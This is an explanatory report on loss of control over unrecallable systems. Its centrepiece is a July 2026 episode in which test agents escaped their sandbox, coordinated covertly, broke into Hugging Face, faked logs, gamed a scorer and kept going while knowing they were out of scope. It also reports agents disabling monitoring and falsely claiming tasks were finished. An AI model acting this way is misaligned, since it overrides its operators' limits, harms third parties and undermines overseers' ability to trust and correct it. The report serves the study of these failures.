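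On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that had no emergency stop. Spafford, in *The Internet Worm Program*, reports that it broke into computers through flaws in common Unix programs, spread to thousands of machines and disrupted the internet for many days. Morris had made the worm check whether a machine already had a copy. Because administrators could have kept the worm out by faking a "yes", he made a new copy stay one time in seven regardless of the answer. Copies piled up until machines could do nothing but run them. New copies appeared faster than administrators could kill them, and a restarted machine was overloaded again within minutes.

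That night a friend of Morris's at Harvard helped him send an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm. The appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction in 1991 said the network was so clogged that the message got through too late. According to Tom's Hardware's *On this day in 1988 the Morris worm slithered out*, another friend accidentally revealed Morris's initials. Morris was sentenced to a fine, probation and 400 hours of community service.

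Both worms went wrong in ways their makers hadn't foreseen, but Shoch and Hupp were better placed to respond. They had a stop message, and their employer owned every machine the worm could use, while Morris's copies ran on strangers' computers. A stop message in his worm might also have helped administrators, who could have found it in the code and used it. Anyone who wants a program to resist removal therefore has a reason to leave out the emergency stop, even though they may need it later.

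### Contracts that nobody can change

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. The computers that maintain the shared ledger all run it and check one another's results. Its author can't change it afterwards unless she included a way to do so.

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Its investors voted on what to fund, so they didn't have to trust a manager with the money. According to a 2017 investigation by the SEC, it raised about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth around $150 million. On 17 June 2016 an attacker began to drain it. The contract paid out an investor's share before recording the payment, so the attacker's program could withdraw the same share repeatedly. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund.

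Nobody could repair the contract, but its rules kept the attacker from moving the ether elsewhere for several weeks, which left time to intervene. Ethereum's developers wrote new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it, and on 20 July most of the people who maintained the ledger switched to it. A minority refused, arguing that a ledger people can rewrite under pressure is no better than a bank. They kept the original ledger running under the name Ethereum Classic, and the attacker kept the ether on that ledger.

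The DAO's contract could not be changed unless the people who ran the ledger intervened. Overruling it required thousands of people to agree within weeks. They did so because the theft was large, there were many victims and the thief could not yet spend the ether. A smaller theft, or one in which the thief could spend the ether at once, would probably not have been reversed.

Tornado Cash, also on Ethereum, hides where money comes from. People deposit fixed amounts into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amounts to new addresses, using a mathematical proof that they made a deposit without revealing which one. At first the developers could update the pools. In May 2020, after more than 1,000 volunteers had helped set up the final version, the developers permanently gave up that power, so nobody could change the pools or shut them down.

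The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used the service to launder more than $7 billion. Six users sued. In November 2024 the appeals court for the Fifth Circuit decided, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them, control them or keep anyone else from using them. The law the Treasury relied on allows it to block property, so the court held that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

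In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two more serious charges. Prosecutors pointed out that the team had kept running the website through which most people used the pools. Discarding the keys put the code beyond the reach of one US law, but it didn't free the developers from responsibility, and it left them unable to block thieves even if they wanted to.

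### Agents that hold their own money

Tornado Cash follows fixed rules, so anyone who reads the code can work out what it will do. Since 2024 developers have used similar methods for language-model agents, whose behaviour is much harder to predict. Their models are too large to run on a blockchain, so these agents often run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the owner of the machine can't look into or alter. The agent's keys stay inside it, and the processor can prove to outsiders which code is running.

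Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent as one that can keep itself running by acquiring and spending resources, with no continuing human involvement. They describe four levels, which also indicate who could still stop the agent:

- At level 1 a person supplies the accounts and the computing power, and can end the agent by withdrawing them.
- At level 2 the agent pays its own way but depends on a particular host, which can shut it down however much money it has.
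- At level 3 it can set up copies of itself elsewhere, so stopping one copy is not enough.
- At level 4 it can also change its own methods and code when conditions change.

To reach level 2, an agent's expected revenue over some period must at least equal its costs:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*<sub>op</sub>

The costs include running the model, renting servers, paying for tools and transactions, and repeating failed work. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. Running that model for a full week would cost about $168, leaving an agent with that income about $32 for everything else. The two figures come from different systems, but they show how narrow the margin can be.

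#### What these agents have done

The first of these agents to become famous was Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey launched on Twitter in June 2024. It asked for money and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its followers then created a cryptocurrency around it that was briefly worth $1 billion. Hu and colleagues recount that Ayrey considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the agent's assets, with trustees to guide it.

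Spore.fun went further, with agents that run in sealed environments, hold their own wallets and issue tokens (small cryptocurrencies) to pay for their upkeep. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent could produce two offspring once its tokens were worth $500,000 in total, and holders of the parent's tokens voted on what the offspring would be like. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) reports that some agents survived and others died out, that agents exploited quirks of the trading platform, and that descendants came to behave differently from one another.

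In February 2026 the developer Roland Bewick announced that his agent had rented a server and bought model credits for a second agent without human help. Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d'un agent IA OpenClaw* bases its account on his own post, and the agent used a wallet he had connected to it. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (September 2026) describes a network of file-sharing servers meant to earn money and rent more servers after a person starts the first one. Its developers tested the program on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace before any full-scale launch.

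#### How far they still depend on people

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) states that no human can intervene to stop the Spore.fun agents. But a developer told Hu and colleagues that his team had added a kill switch, which makes the server stop running an agent if the value of its tokens falls for two weeks. Both accounts could be accurate if nobody can trigger the switch manually. Even so, it is a poor safety measure. It responds to a falling price and not to harm, so an agent that profits from defrauding people would keep running.

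Outsiders often can't tell whether an agent acts alone. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) examined ten prominent crypto projects that present themselves as AI investment agents, using data up to November 2025. Only three actively traded pooled money. Two used passive strategies, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades. Four of the ten published their wallet addresses, but even then the researchers couldn't establish whether software or a person had started each transaction, because the ledger doesn't record this. Contributors to one popular framework told them that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. Two of the three researchers work for a crypto investment firm, which had little to gain from finding that the projects were less autonomous than advertised.

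*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey, distinguishes an agent's ability to decide for itself from a program's ability to keep running when somebody wants it stopped. It explains that a wallet alone provides neither, since an operator can still shut down the server or the model. Cryptoast makes the same point about Automaton, which relies on models that a few large companies run. One of Hu's interviewees expected most agents to collapse if somebody cut off their data or access to a model.

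Qu and colleagues judged in April 2026 that there was still limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long. They cite a benchmark on which a leading agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects, but that result dates from 2025, and newer models are much more capable. No model met the standard for an employee in Hong's more recent tests, though an agent could cover its costs with far less skill than that. The public record up to late 2026 contains agents that hold money, buy services and produce successors under rules that people wrote, but no well-documented case of one that has covered its costs from its own earnings for months with no person behind it.

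#### When nobody can correct the agent

An agent in the sealed environment can still be manipulated through what it reads, even though its developer can't interfere with it. In the Spore.fun experiment, attackers flooded an agent's Twitter feed with claims about a token until the agent believed it owned the token. An ordinary operator could delete the false memory, as in the island experiment, but if the developers have locked themselves out, it may stay.

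Hu and colleagues see a dilemma in whether to give an agent a kill switch. A switch controlled by the developer restores the human power that the design was meant to remove, but an agent without one can't be trusted either, because language models make mistakes and people can manipulate them. Some of their interviewees suggested a compromise in which several people hold keys and a set number must agree before anyone can freeze or update the agent. If any three of five trustees can freeze it, the developer can't take the money alone, and the trustees can still act when the agent goes wrong. Because enough trustees have to be available and agree, this arrangement suits slow harms better than fast ones.

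Responsibility is also harder to assign. When a company runs an agent on its own servers, a victim knows whom to sue. With a sealed agent, the possible defendants include the original developer, the token holders and the owners of the machines that host it. One developer told Hu and colleagues that his team remained legally responsible for an agent because they controlled whether it kept running. If he is right, a builder could see giving up that control as a way to avoid legal responsibility, but the courts didn't accept that argument from Grokster or Pertsev.

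### Published model weights

A company that runs an agent's model can cut the agent off by closing an account. It loses that power if it publishes the model's weights, because the agent's operator can then run a copy on other machines.

When a designer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can ban a user, add a filter or replace the model for everyone overnight. A designer that publishes the weights gives up the power to stop, change or locate the model. Anyone who downloads them has a complete copy that runs without an internet connection. Taking down the download page affects only people who haven't yet downloaded the weights, and a corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it. The designer could build an off switch into the software that comes with the weights, but users can replace that software. The licence may forbid harmful uses, but the designer can't enforce it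 against someone it can't find.

Once a model is published, others can undo its safety training. Hu and colleagues cite research in which a few hours of further training entirely removed an open model's safeguards.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted them publicly, and copies continued to circulate even though Meta asked websites to remove them.

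Companies publish weights for good reasons. Researchers can study the model directly, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' records to anyone. Users also know that the model will still work if the company closes, raises its prices or changes its mind. They have that assurance because the company can't take the model back, which is also what makes publishing the weights dangerous.

Once a model's weights are published, no one can switch off all the copies, but each operator can still control its own. If the payments company ran its coding agent on published weights, it could switch the agent off as easily as before. It would also have the advantage that nobody else could change the model without its knowledge.

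Designers can't correct their decision later, so they have to look for dangers beforehand, including those that appear after somebody removes the safeguards. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible at harmful tasks in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what others might do with the models. Such a test can cover only the methods and tools that exist at the time, but the weights remain available to people who later have better methods and tools.

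### Weapons that select their own targets

The US Department of Defense's policy, Directive 3000.09 (last reissued in 2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." This includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, as long as they don't need that person's input. An autonomous weapon may therefore still be recallable, like a ship's automatic missile defence, which the crew can switch off. If a drone hunts for targets after losing its radio link, however, its operators can't call it back.

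The directive allows both kinds and doesn't require a person to approve each attack. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A system must also finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask for further instructions. These limits partly replace the power to recall the weapon, provided that they still work when radio contact is lost.

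#### The military arguments

The strongest military arguments for these weapons are that they can keep working when the enemy blocks the signal a piloted drone needs, and that they can respond without waiting for approval that may come too late. Autonomy also lets one person direct many drones and keeps soldiers away from the fighting. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they don't act out of fear or anger.

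However, jamming also prevents a commander from correcting a mistake. Suppose a commander launches a drone to attack vehicles in a certain area, and ten minutes later a bus of refugees enters the area. The commander can call off the attack if the link still works, but otherwise has to rely on the drone to recognise the bus. The same applies if the enemy surrenders. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross contrasts such weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable. Commanders also have reason to worry, since an unpredictable weapon can hit their own side.

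*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, also warns of the risks of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks and biased algorithms. It adds that holding anyone accountable for violations of the law would become harder.

The argument from speed is most convincing for missile defences, which have a narrow task, an easily recognised target and a crew that can turn them off. It is much weaker for weapons that search a wide area for people. Attackers often have time to wait for a decision, and telling a fighter from a civilian takes the kind of judgement that machines are worst at.

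#### The UN talks

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already regulates one kind of weapon that nobody can recall. Its revised protocol on mines, agreed in 1996, requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within a set time, with a backup that deactivates any that fail to do so. A built-in time limit can partly replace a recall signal, and it works without communication.

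The members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Diplomats said that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure. Ukraine has more reason than most countries to want drones that work despite jamming, but it was among those that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

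The convention works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. Early on 21 November the delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding. The chair, Julien Thoeni, called this an important achievement after more than ten years of talks, while Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. For now, no treaty specifically restricts autonomous weapons. Activists say armed forces have already used drones that can strike targets independently, though so far only in a few cases.

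Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare to negotiate outside the convention, where a single country couldn't block a treaty. Governments dissatisfied with the 1996 mines protocol negotiated this way and agreed on a complete ban on anti-personnel mines the following year. The United States and Russia never joined the ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons reached the same way might also lack the countries that build most of these weapons.

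## Tracing an accidental loss of control

After an accidental loss of control, an operator has to work out from the records which powers it lost and when, whereas people who build a system that nobody can recall know which powers they are giving up. The operator can ask what people told the system to do, what the system could do, who could have noticed a problem, when they noticed it, and what stopped it.

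Suppose the payments company's coding agent deletes the customer database overnight. The engineer may have told it to clear out old data without saying which data. Its login may have given it access to a database it didn't need. A warning may have gone to an email address that nobody checks. All three problems can be present at once, and a company that only rewrites the instruction will leave the other two unfixed.

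The best-documented accident of this kind happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The July 2026 intrusion and its records

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack software, so it ran them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a target program to capture a "flag", a hidden string of text that shows it got in. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

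| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents' traffic crashes an internal service; OpenAI finds that someone has gained administrator access to it and takes it offline |
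| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who ran the agents |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads staff to the agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and begins shutting down the tests |
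| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face published its notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside account of what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

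The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. That was too much to read in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it. This was one of the two models in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI and the investigators also agreed on a scope that left out the models' training, the company's safeguards and everything the agents did after 13 July.

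Another weakness of the transcripts is that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7% of them, apparently as small tests of whether they could. Records from outside OpenAI are therefore valuable. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the attackers took from 9 to 13 July, and the two companies linked the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in.

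### Instructions and abilities

OpenAI explicitly told each agent to use only the intended flaw and claimed that the agent would fail the task if it used anything else. According to the public broadcaster KQED, OpenAI had ordered the models to hack but had not ordered them to break into another company's servers.

Wijk and colleagues often found agents noting in their written reasoning that their actions were out of scope. They found none that had concluded the actions were part of the task, so a misunderstanding doesn't explain the attack. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond what OpenAI intended, but said it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

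Many of the tasks were probably impossible. For 198 of the 898 tasks, or about 22%, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. One possible reason this estimate is higher is that OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so an agent could pass a task without exploiting the intended flaw.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, with no access to the open internet. But agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them use a shared internal service that could reach the internet. Agents used that service to post messages to each other and to get out of their sandboxes. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally keep its models from dangerous cyber work, to measure their full ability. A reviewer who scored these agents from their settings, as Cihon and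 colleagues did with AutoGen, would have recorded isolation that didn't exist in practice.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and once the attack was under way, over 90% of the agents active on the board took part.

The board also made the agents more capable as a group than any one of them was alone. The agent that started the board was running low on budget, so it passed its notes to another agent with the same task and far more budget left, which then assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task because the results might help the rest. Wijk and colleagues conclude that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached the group's results, even if it ran for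 a very long time. Most capability measures test agents one at a time, and an operator who tests them that way would not have predicted this.

In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of its machines. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, which appeared to concern the tests. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

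The agents held back in some ways, but no operator could have planned around those limits. One avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of what it called huge ethical risks, but it kept using stolen credentials. Another suggested emailing a researcher to ask politely for access to a dataset. It dropped the idea after a fellow agent vetoed it as social engineering (tricking people into giving access), even though the agents were breaking into a company's servers.

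### Six weeks of warnings

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and found cases of internet access that the rules forbade. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were exchanging messages and using the shared service to reach other parts of the network. They advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the service.

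The people who responded on 5 July treated this as a software break-in. They closed the flaw, withdrew the shared login and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the message board. This was a reasonable way to repair the service, but OpenAI then ran the same research model on the same impossible tasks, and within about a day agents had found a different way out. Knight Capital had made a similar mistake in 2011, when it fixed one source of bad orders without checking for others.

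This time there were weeks in which to intervene, since agents first reached the internet through the shared service by 26 May, 46 days before the first break-in at Hugging Face. People noticed the signs, and OpenAI had the power to stop its own tests, but it failed to understand what was happening. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the July response didn't know about the message board or grasp what it meant for agents to be talking to one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

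OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning and flags misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so the software might do worse on incidents its makers haven't studied.

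The agents were the largest group of witnesses. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which did so. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and others saw no way to reach anyone, though they didn't look for one. A few agents refused to join the attack, but their refusals didn't help the operator because nobody heard about them.

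Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the break-in. It uses language models to sort through its security data, and this system connected the signals that revealed the intrusion. Its staff then wanted AI help in analysing the attack, but the commercial models they tried refused because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator's request from an attacker's. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on their own machines. By 16 July they knew that an AI system had carried out the attack but not whose it was. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data.

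### What stopped the agents

Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, so nobody there tried to stop it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process killed them, since none of the agents had discussed running out of budget at that moment. The attack lost much of its force, apparently by luck. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

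That ended the attack on Hugging Face, but agents worked their way through OpenAI's own research network until 19 July and gained full administrator access to a cluster of machines. Some ran on a different model and got in using material that earlier agents had left behind. Stopping an agent doesn't remove the accounts, files and keys it has created, so an investigator has to list those as well.

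The alert on 19 July led to a much stronger response. Early the next day, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the research model and closely related models, but it later found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July. The company took nine days to find and stop all the copies on its own machines.

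Whether OpenAI lost control depends on which earlier definition is used. The incident met the EU code's definition because, for several days in July, OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing and so could not reliably direct or correct them. It did not meet the Safety Report's stricter definition because OpenAI regained control without prohibitive difficulty. None of the agents is known to have defied an order to shut down, so an off-switch test would have missed the problem, which was that nobody knew there was a reason to use the switch.

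### Why the agents did it

OpenAI blames the agents' pursuit of a high test score, impossible tasks with no acceptable way to give up, and habits the models picked up in training.

#### The score

The agents were pursuing a proxy, and they misjudged how it worked. Within hours of starting the board, they could produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check how they got the flag. They attacked Hugging Face partly to find out how to get past this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags immediately for full marks, and the attack did not improve their scores.

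The accounts differ a little over what the agents were looking for. OpenAI's summary emphasizes solutions to copy, while Wijk and colleagues consider information about the scorer the more important aim. They had analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' past attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or past attempts were for about 30. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail, and the two motives are hard to separate. Either way, the agents were trying to pass a test. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

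#### No way to give up

The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This is strong evidence that impossible tasks drove the agents to look for workarounds. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and rewarded it for finishing tasks, so an agent that correctly reported that its task couldn't be done would have failed. Agents that reasoned longer were also more likely to join the board, though that may be partly because they had more time to find it.

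#### Habits from training

OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that it had often rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one task, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time on a practice social-media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time. Training rewarded this as a success, which made similar behaviour more likely.

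In one training run that contributed to the model, agents probed the limits of their environment more and more often. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common, but serious cases, such as agents passing data to one another, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks that models trained to work in teams had begun to cooperate where nobody had asked them to. This explanation fits the July events well, but it rests on OpenAI's own analysis, since training was outside the scope of the independent inquiry. The rise in these behaviours during training also doesn't show how much each contributed to the attack.

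Agents also adopted one another's goals. One agent hesitated because it thought it shouldn't harm systems outside the test. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and went ahead. People do this too, but a person would usually ask who had the right to give the order.

The harness and instructions also mattered. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the test used ChatGPT's ordinary harness and instructions, though OpenAI's report calls such experiments preliminary. If the result holds up, customers were at much less risk than the July events suggest, and OpenAI was running its most persistent model with its weakest protections.

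### Other accidents in 2026

Other companies had similar accidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta both found their systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the Anthropic cases dated back to April and happened during tests the company had set up incorrectly.

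In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model tried to abort what it was doing, but its attempts failed. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, recognised that they were out of bounds and kept going. A model's willingness to stop therefore doesn't guarantee that the work will end.

In November OpenAI reported that after an agent's working text was compressed, the agent pursued a task nobody had given it. Harnesses compress this text when it grows too long for the model, usually by replacing the older part with a summary. The older part may include the engineer's request, and if the summary distorts or omits it, the agent continues with a different account of its task. An investigator who reads only the original request will find nothing wrong with it. She also needs the compressed text the agent was working from when it went astray, so the harness has to save a copy of that text after every compression.

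Agents can also cause monitoring to fail. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's lawsuit cites an October report by OpenAI that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. When agents can do this, an operator can't treat the absence of alerts as evidence that nothing happened.

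*Agents of Chaos* (2026) shows how similar failures arise with much less capable behaviour. Twenty researchers spent two weeks working with, and sometimes against, agents that had email accounts, file storage and persistent memory, and could run commands. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed private information or took destructive actions. Others reported that they had finished a task when the state of the machine showed they had not. In one case, an agent disabled its own email setup to protect a stranger's secret, a response far out of proportion to the request.

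These agents could take steps that nobody could easily undo, but they didn't recognise when a decision was beyond them and belonged to their owner. The researchers were looking for failures, so the cases don't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. They do show that an agent can get out of control without finding unknown software flaws, because its owner may already have given it everything it needs.

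### Counting incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has tried to count incidents in which AI systems appear to deceive their users or act against their wishes. It found 698 from October 2025 to March 2026, an average of about 116 a month. In July 2026 it found 306, about 2.6 times that average.

The think tank gathers its cases from posts on X, where users describe what an AI system did and often attach a screenshot or a transcript. This method can pick up incidents that no company has disclosed. But a case enters the count only if the user notices it, decides to post about it on that particular site, and gives enough detail for someone to judge it. If *N* is the number of times people use AI systems in a month, *r* is the share of uses that lead to an incident, and *q* is the chance that an incident ends up in the count, then the expected count is

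*C* = *N* × *r* × *q*

The think tank observes *C*, but the rate that matters to an operator is *r*. Suppose people used agents twice as much in July as in an average month of the earlier period, and an incident was 30% more likely to be counted. The count would then rise 2.6-fold without any change in *r*. Both assumptions are realistic, because the use of agents has grown quickly and the news about Hugging Face in the second half of July gave people a reason to watch their agents and post about them. But the count doesn't rule out a rise in *r* as well.

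Posts can also mislead because a user mistook an ordinary error for deception, or asked the system to misbehave and left that out of the screenshot. The most serious incidents may be missing altogether because they happen inside companies. The public could not, for example, have posted about OpenAI's message board in June.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has compiled a separate list of 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The two totals are compatible because they come from different sources and cover different things. There is also no agreed way to count incidents. The July attack could count as one incident, as 700 if each agent counts, or as several if the break-ins at OpenAI count separately.

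These lists are still useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, and a well-documented case proves that a failure is possible. To estimate how often failures happen, an operator has to use its own records. If the payments company runs 2,000 agent sessions a month, reviews a random 200 and finds one in which the agent exceeded its instructions, that suggests a rate of around 0.5%. The estimate is rough because it rests on a single case, but the company knows how many sessions it reviewed. METR wants AI companies to track their incidents systematically. It also wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models involved and examine their training data. In the inquiry into the July attack, the investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model behind most of the activity, and their work didn't cover training.

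### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state claims this was unfair competition and a public nuisance. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

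According to NPR, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That would be more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. The number can't be compared with METR's 44 without knowing what the company and the state counted as a loss of control. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of poor security, obstructing the state's investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns.

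OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Disclosures from Anthropic and Meta partly support its first point, but other companies' accidents don't establish that OpenAI took enough care.

The case is likely to depend largely on what OpenAI could have foreseen. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", given the company's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's technical report describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the independent investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that might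 be the last.

OpenAI probably couldn't have predicted the particular software flaws, since nobody had known about them. It had much better reason to expect that its agents would try to get out, because they had already done so in May and June. The alert of 27 June is the hardest fact for the company to explain, since staff identified the test causing the trouble and let it run. In the company's favour, it paused the tests after 5 July and published most of the evidence now used against it.

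Schneier, who writes about computer security, asked in August why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI for computer fraud, and how the attack differed from the Morris worm. One difference is intent. The court that upheld Morris's conviction ruled that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter other people's computers without permission, but not that he meant to cause damage. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. California's civil suit doesn't depend on proving such intent. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay damages and give up any profits from the disputed conduct.

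## Taking back control, and when it cannot be done

An operator who finds an agent acting outside its limits has to judge how serious the situation is before deciding what to shut down. Ending one session would lose the payments company an evening's work, while disconnecting every machine the agent might have reached could stop customers from paying. Two organisations have published scales for grading a loss of control.

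### How much control the operator has lost

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research place events on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They plotted 12 scenarios from the literature and derived three grades:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
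- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

An event counts as a deviation if it stays below the economic threshold that the US government uses to identify national-level events. Stix and colleagues don't regard the boundaries as exact. They also used economic impact as a stand-in for both axes, so their graph can't easily show a low-damage event that nobody can stop.

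The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, borrowed a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, list seven behaviours to watch for: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. They then define five warning levels above normal operation, which is level 0:

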